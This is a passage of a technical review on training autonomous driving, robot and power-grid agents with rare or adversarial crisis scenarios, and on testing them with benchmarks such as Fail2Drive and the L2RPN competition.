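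The hard buckets are imperfect evidence because the difficulty model that defined them also chose the training data. As in a matched update, both training and test lean towards situations the model rates as dangerous. Two results offer some reassurance. Although the model learned only from collisions and near-misses, the agents also left the road and the route more often in the buckets it rated harder, so the score seems to capture more than the risk of collision. The fall in collisions on the full random sample also doesn't depend on the scores.

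But if the model couldn't detect a hazard, that would affect both the training and the test. Its input for each recording was two top-down images, one showing the car's own path and the other showing the road layout and surrounding traffic, and neither shows ice. If the model rated an icy junction as easy, the schemes would rarely include it in training and the test would count it as an ordinary segment.

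Traffic in the main test replayed its recorded movements and could not react. In an additional test on busier segments, the researchers replaced some of the other vehicles with learned drivers that could react. The steep-scheme agent still collided less often, in 1.16% of segments against 1.47% for the random-tenth agent. But it also made less progress along its route, 75.5% against 84.6%, which may explain part of its safety. Dividing collisions by progress, as a rough correction, reduces its advantage from 21% to 12%. Bronstein and colleagues had no explanation for the lost progress.

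### Training with the weight put back

The same study directly tested the weight p/q, which restores the original average after enrichment. In this version, the algorithm checked every 1,000 steps which buckets the agent was doing badly on and sampled those more often. With the stronger of two settings, it drew at least 75% of its samples from the hardest bucket. The researchers then multiplied each loss by (p/q)^β, where β = 0 leaves the weight out and β = 1 applies it in full.

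Without the weight, the collision rate was 1.06%, the lowest in the study. With β = 0.5 it was 1.47%, and with the full weight it was 1.99%, clearly worse than training on a random tenth. The full weight cancels the enrichment, but it also makes the agent's updates noisy, because the agent learns ordinary driving from a few heavily weighted examples. If three quarters of the samples come from one of the ten buckets, each of the other nine supplies less than 3% on average, and its segments need a weight of about 3.6 to compensate.

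One weighted variant had the lowest overall failure rate, 2.83%. It sampled almost evenly and used a method that gives extra weight to the buckets with the worst losses. Luck probably contributed to this result, because the researchers tried more than a dozen variants and a slightly stronger setting of the method did worse.

### Artificial collisions

Recorded driving logs contain very few real crashes, even among the hardest scenes. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) introduces COSTER, a method that creates artificial crashes by starting from the moment of impact. COSTER takes a recorded scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and predicts where other vehicles could plausibly be around the test car and how fast they might be going. It picks the moment when those speeds are hardest to predict, because unpredictable speeds tend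 to accompany a higher risk of collision. It places a new vehicle in contact with the car at that moment, then works backwards to construct a path the vehicle could have taken to get there.

Kim and Choi compared COSTER with three other generators. CAT takes a vehicle already in the recording and selects a path for it likely to end in a collision. SEAL also redirects an existing vehicle, using learned driving skills. Adv-BMT inserts a new vehicle and works backwards as COSTER does, but places the vehicle at random and always uses the same collision time.

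The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents on 1,000 scenarios from each of the four generators, and another agent on 1,000 unmodified recordings. They tested all the agents on 200 ordinary recordings and on a hard set, the fifth of the Waymo scenarios that SafeShift, an independent scoring method, rated most dangerous. None of the four generators was used to select the hard set, so it is a fairer test than groups of scenarios defined by the training method itself. A run counts as completed if the agent finishes its route without colliding or leaving the road.

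| Training scenarios | Ordinary: completed | Ordinary: collisions | Hard: completed | Hard: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified logs | 68% | 17% | 30% | 32% |
| CAT | 67% | 18% | 29% | 33% |
| SEAL | 69% | 16% | 35% | 27% |
| Adv-BMT | 64% | 20% | 26% | 38% |
| COSTER, one path per collision | 71% | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| COSTER, five paths per collision | 73% | 15% | 41% | 22% |

COSTER's main result, a 31% reduction in collisions on the hard set (from 32% to 22%), comes from the version trained on five different approach paths for each collision. The version trained on one path, which is closer to the other generators, reduced collisions by 25%. Neither version did worse on ordinary recordings. The small gains there could be chance, since a fall from 17% to 15% in 200 recordings is about four fewer collisions.

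CAT made no measurable difference, and Adv-BMT seems to have made the agent worse on both tests. This is probably because Adv-BMT's vehicles behaved unrealistically, not because its scenarios lacked danger, since every one ends in a collision. The inserted vehicle crossed the edge of the road in 62% of Adv-BMT's scenarios, compared with 10% of COSTER's. When Kim and Choi gave COSTER's path generator the random placements of Adv-BMT, the share was still 52%, so the vehicle's starting position accounted for most of the crossings.

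Realism only partly explains how well scenarios train an agent. SEAL's scenarios trained a better agent than CAT's, even though CAT's vehicles left the road less often (12% against 19%) and hit the car from a wider range of angles. Measures of realism and variety can evidently rank two generators in the wrong order, so choosing between them requires training an agent on each one's scenarios and testing it.

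The agents may have avoided a trade-off with ordinary driving partly because they were weak. Even the best one crashed in 15% of ordinary recordings, and an agent that weak can improve at everything at once. Waymo's agents, which collided in about 1.5% of ordinary segments, had more ordinary driving skill to lose. The scenarios also keep the recorded traffic and add only one vehicle, so the agent probably still got plenty of practice in normal driving before each collision.

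### Collisions that a driver could have avoided

A driving agent can learn little from a crash that nobody could have avoided. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore train an adversary to stay close to the point where a crash becomes unavoidable. At each moment, they use the positions and speeds of the two vehicles to calculate whether maximum braking and steering could still prevent a collision. The adversary learns to increase the danger as long as a collision is preventable, and to back off if an unavoidable one is imminent.

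The test used SafeBench, a suite of eight scenario types in the CARLA driving simulator. The agent collided in 85.4% of the dangerous test cases before the extra training and in 7.2% afterwards. Training on scenarios from ChatScene, an earlier generator, reduced the rate to 13.4%. ChatScene training led to fewer collisions in straight-road obstacle scenarios (5% against 20%) but far more in lane changes (55% against 12.5%). The average is therefore a poor guide to which generator suits a particular scenario type.

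The fall from 85.4% to 7.2% is much larger than anything in the Waymo study or COSTER, but the test was easier to prepare for. The researchers trained a separate version of the agent for each scenario type, then tested it on two new routes of the same type, with about 40 cases per type. The new routes guard against memorised positions, but no version was tested on a type of scenario it hadn't trained on. The agent also received only four numbers about its surroundings, including whether there was a vehicle ahead, so it may have learned little more than to be careful whenever there was one.

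An overall score that includes the agent's progress along its route also rose, from 0.525 to 0.898, so the agent can't have improved just by staying still. But in their main experiments, Ruan and colleagues did not test the agent in ordinary traffic, where too much caution would do the most harm.

### One danger repeated, or ten different ones

Half of an enriched training set can be crises even if it contains only one distinct crisis, copied many times. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a small artificial task to separate the share of dangerous examples from their coverage. A network has to sort points on a plane into two groups. One rule gives the right answer nearly everywhere, but ten small regions contain exceptions, which stand in for crises.

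Both training sets have 10 critical examples and 100 ordinary ones, so the share of critical examples is the same. In set A, the critical examples all come from one region and the ordinary ones from ten. In set B, the critical examples come from all ten critical regions and the ordinary ones from a single region. In the nine critical regions missing from A, the network trained on B was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the network trained on A. On ordinary points, the network trained on B was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the one trained on A.

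B did worse on ordinary points because the design took ordinary regions away from it, so the result doesn't show that variety among crises harms ordinary performance by itself. The result applies to a fixed budget, where each new kind of crisis replaces something else. With a larger budget, a developer could include all ten critical regions and all ten ordinary ones.

He and colleagues also derive how much variety helps. Suppose a training set contains N critical examples, and ρ is the average correlation between the updates they produce. Compared with repeating one random example N times, the variance of the average update is multiplied by

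[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For ten unrelated examples, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to a tenth of its original value. If the ten are slight variations on one cut-in, with ρ = 0.9, it falls only to 0.91 of that value, so nine of them add almost nothing. COSTER's results fit this pattern. Giving the agent five paths into each collision instead of one reduced collisions on the hard set by only two percentage points, presumably because the five paths were so similar. However, He and colleagues did not measure ρ in their robot experiments, so the formula explains why variety should help but not how much it helped there.

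The same analysis gives each scenario's ideal sampling probability, which is proportional to p(s) · ‖g(s)‖, where p(s) is how often scenario s occurs in operation and ‖g(s)‖ is the size of the update it would produce. This choice minimises the variance of the weighted update. Failure risk is only a proxy for update size, because an agent learns nothing from an unavoidable crash, however high its risk, but may learn a great deal from a near-miss that counts as a success. The Waymo team had already partly corrected for this by counting near-misses as trouble, as had Ruan and colleagues by ruling out unavoidable crashes.

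### Keeping the old policy for ordinary driving

He and colleagues extended a method that Feng and colleagues had developed for cars, and ran their main experiments on robots. After each round of trials, a criticality model learns to predict from the current situation whether the robot will fail. The developer uses its predictions to choose risky scenarios, trains a copy of the policy on them as a specialist, and repeats the process if needed. At run time, a gate gives control to the specialist when the predicted risk is high and to the frozen original policy otherwise.

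Three of the tasks show the reason for keeping the original. LIBERO and RoboTwin are simulated tests of robot arms that follow instructions, and in the third task a real arm had to pick up a banana.

| Failure rate | Original policy | Specialist alone | Both, with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.87% | 2.13% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin | 14.40% | 16.30% | 13.30% |
| Real arm | 11.15% | 6.05% | 3.72% |

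On both simulated tests, the specialist did worse overall than the policy it was meant to improve, but the two combined did better than either alone. Further training on randomly chosen RoboTwin scenarios raised the failure rate even more than training on dangerous ones, to 20.70%. Some of the lost skill therefore seems to come from any further training of a finished policy, and freezing the original protects against that too.

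In a simulated task in which outside forces push an arm as it works, the specialist needed no gate. After twelve rounds of training, it failed in 2.34% of runs, compared with 3.36% for a policy trained on random forces for the same number of rounds. For a four-legged robot walking on simulated rough ground, failures fell from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000, a reduction of 59%. About half of that reduction came from adjusting the gate's threshold after training.

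On some tasks, the evidence for choosing risky scenarios is weaker than the gains suggest. A policy retrained on random LIBERO scenarios and given the same kind of gate reached 1.68%, and the difference from 1.40% could be chance. The same comparison on RoboTwin gave 14.00%, so the gate accounts for part of the gain there as well. The real arm's results come from 50 weighted trials, which are about as informative as 12 unweighted ones.

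A gate has drawbacks. The robot must carry two policies, and the gate preserves ordinary performance only if it identifies ordinary situations correctly. On LIBERO and RoboTwin, the gate used exact object positions from the simulator, and a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have these. In a car, if the risk model missed a crisis, a policy that was never trained for it would have to handle it.

### Self-play as an alternative

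All of these methods require a developer to find or generate the crises that matter. Supporters of self-play argue that this is unnecessary if the agent gets enough varied practice. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without any human driving data, in simulated traffic where copies of the policy controlled the other road users. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow, which simulates 42 years of driving per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

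At the start, every copy drives badly, so each one constantly has to deal with reckless drivers around it and with its own mistakes. As the policy improves, the surrounding cars also drive better, and the encounters become more demanding. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a later self-play system, calls this an automatic curriculum. Gigaflow's developers also varied the conditions and gave the agents different reward weights, so that one network could drive in many styles. Near-collisions are therefore much more common in training than on real roads, and nobody has to collect them.

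The policy matched or beat the best earlier systems on three independent benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it outperformed the previous best in scenarios recorded from real human driving, even though it was trained without human data. Nobody had adapted these benchmarks to Gigaflow's training, so the results are better evidence of general skill than results on a hard test set made by the same generator as the training scenarios.

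*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents in simulation. This is the most striking figure, but it is weaker evidence because the policy was tested among copies of itself, and people may do things that those copies never would.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested this with their own self-play policy. They chose 1,000 recorded scenes in which vehicles interacted a lot and varied what controlled the traffic. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and otherwise earns up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The policy averaged 59.5 in traffic driven by a self-play policy and 38.8 among replayed human drivers. They concluded that self-play with ordinary rewards overfits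 to the opponents in training.

The paper's table suggests a milder conclusion. A rule-based planner, which had not learned from any opponents, also fell from 29.1 to 20.6 between the same two kinds of traffic, a drop of 29% compared with 35% for the self-play policy. Replayed cars don't react to the planner, so they are harder for almost every driving system. An imitation model trained on human recordings did improve among replayed drivers, from 33.3 to 37.7, so familiarity with the traffic also matters, but the self-play policy still scored slightly higher.

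The same experiment also shows the trade-off between difficult and ordinary driving. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes with replayed traffic, the rule-based planner scored 56.7 and the self-play policy 53.1. In the interactive scenes, the planner scored only 20.6 to the policy's 38.8, partly because it can't change lanes. Distelzweig and colleagues combined the two by using the rule-based planner until none of its options was acceptable, then switching to the learned policy and checking its proposed actions. The combination scored 61.3 in the random scenes and 41.7 in the interactive ones, better than either component alone. This arrangement resembles the gate for robots, except that a set of rules handles the ordinary driving. Some of the self-play policy's deficit in ordinary scenes may be unrelated to safety, because the test counted comfort and lane-keeping, which the policy's training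 never rewarded.

It is uncertain how much of Gigaflow's success comes from self-play itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that trained alongside up to ten copies of itself with one that trained as the only learner in the same simulator. The two averaged about the same on six closed-loop tests, even though the self-play policy had twice as many training updates, so the amount and variety of practice may matter more than who controls the other cars. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* followed Gigaflow's general approach with other software and did not reach its performance. It did not aim to match Gigaflow's scores, so the shortfall does not refute them, but the 3 million km result remains without independent confirmation.

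Self-play policies can also learn habits that work with copies of themselves but confuse people. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human driving as one of the main obstacles to real-world use, and its training method rewards the agent for behaving as a model of human drivers would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a small amount of human driving data. Both use human data to make the agent predictable rather than to supply rare crises.

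The more basic limit is the simulator. Gigaflow used synthetic maps, and its pedestrians and cyclists moved according to the same equations as its cars. *SHRED* (2026) gives each kind of road user its own way of moving, which should make conflicts between them more realistic. But self-play can still only generate crises that the simulated road users can cause. It can produce cars cutting each other off, but not a flooded underpass or a sofa in the lane. A developer who wants the agent to practise those has to add them to the simulator and decide how often they should appear.

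Some systems leave that choice to another learned policy. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a teacher policy that learns to create scenarios the student finds difficult but can still solve. This combines self-play with enrichment, since the two policies improve together while the teacher keeps raising the share of hard cases. The developer still has to decide what the teacher may change, because a teacher that can move vehicles but not close roads will never train the student on a closed road.

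## Driving models tested on scenarios absent from their training

A driving model that has never trained on closed roads may still stop at one if it has learned in general not to drive into things. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned driving models for this ability. They created 17 scenario classes absent from the models' training and compared each model's driving in these scenarios with its driving in familiar conditions at the same place.

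### Why a high CARLA score can come from memory

The test runs in CARLA, the simulator most researchers use for closed-loop driving. CARLA generates the car's camera images and laser-scanner readings, applies the model's steering and braking, and makes the other traffic react.

The CARLA driving simulator comes with a limited stock of scenarios, such as a parked car that juts into the lane or a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object. Developers train their models on these scenarios and then test them on the same ones. *Bench2Drive*, a popular benchmark, has 220 short routes with dangerous situations, and *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 types of scenario among them. Even when a test route is new to a model, the model has usually seen the type of situation, and the vehicles and objects in it, during training. Roadworks in CARLA, for example, have a standard warning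 sign and traffic cones. A model could learn to change lanes whenever it detects the sign, without learning that something is blocking the lane, and still score well.

### Pairs of routes that differ in one respect

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes, on average 219 metres long, in a large simulated town. One route in each pair uses standard CARLA content. The other keeps the same road, starting positions and traffic, but makes one change. If a model completes the first route and fails the second, the change is a much likelier cause than a difficult bend or heavy traffic. The 17 classes form four groups:

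| Correct response | Scenario classes |
|---|---|
| Drive on as normal | Roadworks beside the road; roadworks in the opposite lane; a picture of a child or a red light on a bus stop or advertisement; objects that leave enough room to pass; a crowd on the pavement |
| Steer round an unfamiliar obstacle | A vehicle parked at an odd angle; roadworks with parts missing or replaced; objects that don't normally appear as obstacles |
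| Brake for an unfamiliar reason | A partly covered stop sign; a car ahead that brakes without brake lights; an ordinary car, not an ambulance, that ignores the right of way; an animal crossing; a pedestrian emerging from behind an unfamiliar object |
| Do something new | Stop for a pedestrian while passing roadworks; stay behind people walking in the lane; wait at a fully blocked road; wait at a wall across the road |

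At the blocked road and the wall, the car has to wait 60 seconds, after which the simulator removes the obstacle.

To check that the new scenarios can be solved, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that reads the exact positions of everything around it from the simulator. It completed 95.3% of the new routes without an infraction, compared with 97.0% of the familiar ones, so nearly all the routes are drivable, at least with perfect information. The researchers wrote rules for the new scenarios after designing them, so the small drop is not evidence that rules generalise better than learning.

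### How the scores work

The success rate is the percentage of routes that a model completes without an infraction. The driving score also gives credit for imperfect runs. It is the share of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which falls with every collision or traffic offence (*Expand-and-Prune*, 2026).

Multiplying route completion by the infraction score can reward a car for stopping early. Suppose a car has one collision in each quarter of a long route, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. If it finishes, it gets 100 × 0.6⁴, or about 13 points. If it stops halfway, it gets 50 × 0.6², or 18. Entrants to CARLA's public leaderboard discovered this and deliberately ended their runs early. The organisers changed the infraction score in March 2025 and advised against comparing results from before and after the change. Early stopping matters much less in Fail2Drive,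 where the routes are so short that cars nearly always reach the end.

Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) in a harmonic mean:

HM = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR)

SimLingo, one of the models, had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0% on the new routes. The harmonic mean of the two is 62.2. This mean is 0 whenever the success rate is 0, however far the car got. A fall from 100 to 0 therefore means that the model went from completing every route cleanly to completing none cleanly, though it may still have driven well for part of the way.

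### What the seven models lost

Each figure in the table is an average over three runs of the benchmark.

| Model | Main input | Success, familiar | Success, new | Harmonic mean, familiar | Harmonic mean, new | Relative change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
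| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |

In relative terms, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% and the harmonic mean by 16.3%. SimLingo's success rate, for instance, fell by 24.3 percentage points from 79.3%, a relative fall of 30.6%.

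Orion and TCP had the smallest falls in harmonic mean, but both failed about half or more of the familiar routes, so their scores had less room to fall. Among the better models, PlanT 2.0 was well ahead of TransFuser++ on familiar routes but slightly behind it on new ones.

Even on Fail2Drive's familiar routes, some models score much lower than they do on Bench2Drive. HiP-AD's driving score falls from 86.8 on Bench2Drive to 74.1 on these routes, and Orion's falls from 77.8 to 53.0. SimLingo and TransFuser++ lose less than three points. Overfitting to the Bench2Drive routes could explain the drops, but so could the different mixes of scenarios in the two benchmarks.

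### Stopping for a deer and stopping for a wall

For the detailed analysis, Gerstenecker and colleagues kept only the four models that scored above 70 on familiar routes, because relative changes mean little for the others. UniAD's harmonic mean for steering round unfamiliar obstacles, for example, rose only from about 7 to 13, yet this is an 84% improvement. The table shows the relative change in harmonic mean for the four models.

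| Correct response | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on as normal | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |
| Brake for an unfamiliar reason | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Steer round an unfamiliar obstacle | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Do something new | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |

The models had learned to brake for pedestrians, and much of that skill carried over to animals, especially those with visible, human-like legs, such as deer. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often ignored or misidentified pigs and crocodiles. Three of the four models also coped with covered stop signs. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign offences rose from 6% to 33% of runs because it stopped further back from the line, which CARLA penalises.

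The gap between 7.2% and 53.6% exaggerates the effect of novelty, because the two groups of scenarios are paired with different kinds of routes. When an animal crosses the road, a pedestrian crosses at the same place on the paired route, so both routes contain a hazard. The blocked road, the wall and the people walking in the lane are paired with a route that has no hazard. The drop therefore reflects both having to stop and having to stop for an unfamiliar reason, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

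The failures are still serious. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% at fully blocked roads, even though it received the obstacles' positions from the simulator. SimLingo collided in 87% of runs where people were walking ahead of it in the lane. It can also describe the scene in words, and its descriptions often included a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

All four models scored close to 100 on the empty version of the wall routes and 0 with the wall in place. Four of the five walls carry a life-size picture of a road, and SimLingo planned its path along the road in the picture. The pictures can't fully explain the failures, because the fifth wall is plain brick and no model got past it cleanly either. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects instead of images, so no picture could have misled it.

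### Roadworks without cones

The wall scenario shows that the models lack a skill, but it is too unlike the training scenarios to be evidence of benchmark overfitting. The altered roadworks are better evidence, because they differ from the standard ones in only a few parts and an attentive driver would still go round them. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 with the standard roadworks, but 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and fell from 33 to 0 without it. SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56.

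The four models did similarly with other unfamiliar obstacles, scoring between 11 and 23 when large objects stood in plain view in the lane. The obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s laser data, but the model didn't detect it. PlanT 2.0 also made the opposite mistake, swerving round a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, probably because CARLA places cones in similar positions.

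The 100 new routes are divided among 17 classes, so the results rest on about six routes per class and fewer for each version of the roadworks. The three researchers who designed the scenarios had also developed PlanT 2.0 and already knew from earlier tests that it was sensitive to cones. The roadworks are therefore a good test of a specific suspicion, but the average drop partly reflects the researchers' choice of scenarios.

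Each short route has one scenario, so the benchmark also can't show how often a model would brake needlessly on a long drive, or how it would recover from a mistake made minutes earlier. The tests run in CARLA, a simulator whose images are only roughly realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that success in CARLA doesn't guarantee success on real roads, but they consider it a prerequisite. That claim seems too strong for a model trained only on real images, which might do badly in CARLA because the simulator looks artificial.

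### Does broad pretraining help?

SimLingo starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of images and text. That training probably included hay bales and crocodiles, even if never on a CARLA road, so it might help with unusual objects. However, SimLingo's harmonic mean fell by 23.1%, more than that of HiP-AD or TransFuser++, which don't start from a vision-language model. Pretraining alone therefore isn't enough to prevent such a drop. It is unclear whether it helped at all, because SimLingo has a single camera, while HiP-AD has six and TransFuser++ has a laser scanner.

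In a cleaner but narrower comparison, Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo repeatedly on all the Bench2Drive routes, with and without the text it normally writes before choosing an action. Writing the text improved driving on 14.5% of routes and made it worse on 23.6%. Both versions use the same pretrained network, so the result is evidence against generating text all the time, but not against pretraining.

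A study of real driving is more favourable. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) introduced KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second recordings from south-west Germany that concentrates on situations such as road closures, accidents, roadworks and bad weather. They tested existing models on 400 of the recordings without further training. Four were reasoning models, designed to reason about the scene and the intended manoeuvre as well as plan a path. Scores ran from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like the expert driver's.

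Three of the reasoning models scored between 3.91 and 5.06, ahead of all three standard models, which scored between 2.74 and 3.52. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, below two of the standard models. None of these scores is high, because a plan that resembles none of the reference paths gets 3.5 before any deduction for discomfort.

The reasoning doesn't seem to account for the advantage. When Wagner and colleagues removed it, three of the four models did slightly better and one slightly worse, with no change larger than 0.16 points. Reasoning models may instead have better training data or stronger underlying networks. In a wider comparison of ten models, the planned path also departed from the stated actions in at least half of all scenes. Carrying out the stated actions would have improved the average score of all but the two best planners.

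The two studies measure different things, so their results don't conflict. Fail2Drive measures how much a model's performance drops when something familiar becomes unfamiliar. Wagner and colleagues compare overall scores on rare scenes, so a model that drives better everywhere will score higher even if its performance drops just as much. They also score a planned path against recorded or prepared alternatives instead of running a closed-loop test. In a trial on Bench2Drive scenarios, this score correlated at 0.59 with the closed-loop driving score, accounting for only about a third of the variation. However, they use real images, unlike Fail2Drive.

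### Practising near-misses on familiar scenarios

If broad pretraining isn't enough, practice in dangerous situations might help, even if the dangers differ from those in the test. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) trained a version of SimLingo further on standard CARLA training routes that included none of the 17 Fail2Drive scenario classes, so those classes are held out for this model. While the model drove, a rule-based expert took over when it failed or came close to a collision that ordinary braking would not prevent. The model then learned from about 51,000 moments around these takeovers, mixed with some of its original training data, which is a form of enrichment.

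The success rate on the new routes rose from 55% to 66%. On familiar routes it barely changed (79.3% to 80.0%), and the driving score fell from 82.6 to 80.2. The relative drop in harmonic mean between familiar and new routes fell from 23.1% to 12.5%. At fully blocked roads, the retrained model slowed down and stopped, whereas SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the retrained model learned to stop whenever something blocks its path, instead of memorising responses.

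I think this result is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers also replaced SimLingo's language network with a newer one. They found the two comparable in preliminary tests, but the 55% comes from the original SimLingo, so the new network could explain part of the gain. The gain is also only 11 routes out of 100, and some of it could be luck.

### A ban that depends on compliance

Fail2Drive's rules forbid developers to train or fine-tune a model on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects, though they allow general pretraining. The rules mention no way of checking compliance, and developers submit their own scores. Training on the test would be easy, because the routes are public and the same release includes a toolbox for building similar scenarios, in which the rule-based driver can record demonstrations.

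*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case that adds a coordinating program to an existing driving model. The program can take over part of the driving, for example by controlling the speed during a merge. AI coding agents improve the program using records of earlier runs, while the driving model stays the same. The researchers developed the system on Bench2Drive and other CARLA routes, then revised it using Fail2Drive. The table gives success rates over both the familiar and new halves of Fail2Drive.

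| Driving model | Alone | With ROSE-Drive, before revision on Fail2Drive | With ROSE-Drive, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| SimLingo | 67.2% | 80.0% | 92.0% |

Fail2Drive is no longer a held-out test for this system after the revision, although the revision arguably doesn't count as training or fine-tuning because no neural network learned from the benchmark. The 92.0% therefore isn't comparable with the score of a model developed without using the benchmark. Huang and colleagues also report results from before the revision. By then, the system had already gained 18 of its eventual 25 points with AutoMoT and about half of its eventual gain with SimLingo.

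Some of the later gains seem to be general improvement, but others may only reflect a better fit to Fail2Drive. After the Fail2Drive stage, the driving score rose from 44 to 52 with AutoMoT and from 39 to 47 with SimLingo on Longest6, a set of 36 long routes that the researchers never used for revision. But Longest6 tests endurance over long distances rather than new kinds of crisis.

None of these studies trained a model on some of the Fail2Drive classes and tested it on the others, or on newer ones. The toolbox would make such an experiment fairly easy, though the model would be ineligible for the leaderboard.

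## Power-grid agents trained against line failures

The organisers of a 2020 competition for power-grid controllers added line failures to the test and gave entrants the same kind of failure to train on, whereas Fail2Drive's scenarios were new to the driving models it tested. The competition was part of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series started by RTE, France's transmission grid operator. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reviews the 2020 competition's results.

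### How one lost line becomes a blackout

Electricity spreads over every available path between power stations and consumers, so when one line fails, other lines carry its load. Suppose three identical lines run side by side, each at 70% of its safe limit. If one fails, the other two rise to 105%. The overloaded lines heat up, and after a few minutes protective equipment disconnects one of them. The last line then rises to 210% and fails almost at once.

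The agent has to stop this chain early. It can change how much each power station produces, which is expensive, or reroute the power, which costs almost nothing. To reroute, it switches lines on or off or rearranges a substation. Each substation has two conductors, called busbars, and every line, generator and consumer there connects to one of them. Moving some of these connections to the other busbar changes the paths the current can take. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, count 55 arrangements for a substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer. Some larger substations have over 65,000.

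*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that reinforcement learning needs trial and error, which nobody can allow on a real grid. RTE therefore built Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent sees the load on every line, which lines are out, and how much each site produces and consumes. It can simulate an action before committing to it, but it cannot foresee failures. Grid2Op then solves the power-flow equations to find the steady flows and voltages for the new arrangement, and disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long. The episode ends early if any consumers lose power.

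An episode in the 2020 competition lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching an agent that does nothing scored 0, and surviving the week scored 80. Reducing operating costs could raise the score to 100. An entrant's final score was the average over 24 weeks that the organisers kept hidden.

### The same ten lines in training and test

Grid operators traditionally follow the N-1 principle, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. The competition's robustness track tested this with an opponent that disconnects lines. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) explains the opponent's design. It could attack ten of the grid's 59 lines. Once every 24 hours, at a random time, it cut one of them for four hours. It was more likely to cut lines that were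 busier than usual. For example, a line that averaged 45% of its limit was twice as likely to be cut when it was at 90% as a line at its usual load.

The organisers fixed the opponent's rule before the competition and gave entrants the opponent to train with, so the ten lines, the daily frequency and the four-hour duration were the same in training and test. Only the weeks of supply and demand and the opponent's random choices were new. No type of failure was held out for the test, so entrants did not have to cope with the unexpected loss of an eleventh line, or of two lines at once.

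The test on hidden weeks exposed one kind of overfitting. One team had done well on the validation weeks, where entrants could see their scores and adjust their agents, but it lost ten points in the final test. However, the hidden weeks could not show whether an agent had learned to protect the grid in general or only to cope with losing those ten lines.

### Scores with and without attacks

Omnes and colleagues ran agents from the robustness track on two tests that differed mainly in whether the opponent was present. For comparison, they also tested a strong agent from an earlier 2020 competition that had no opponent. That agent, like the winner of the robustness track, came from the Chinese technology company Baidu.

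| Agent | Opponent in training | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, robustness track | Yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Huawei | Yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| State Grid of China | Yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| Baidu, earlier competition | No | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Only reconnects lines | No training | 25.8 | 10.8 |
| Does nothing | No training | 0 | 0 |

The three agents that trained with the opponent did better on both tests, so there is no sign that this training hurt performance in ordinary operation. But Omnes and colleagues had only one strong agent trained without the opponent, and it differed from the others in more than its training scenarios. Baidu's later entry, for instance, gained about ten points from a new training method based on evolutionary search. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the attacks.

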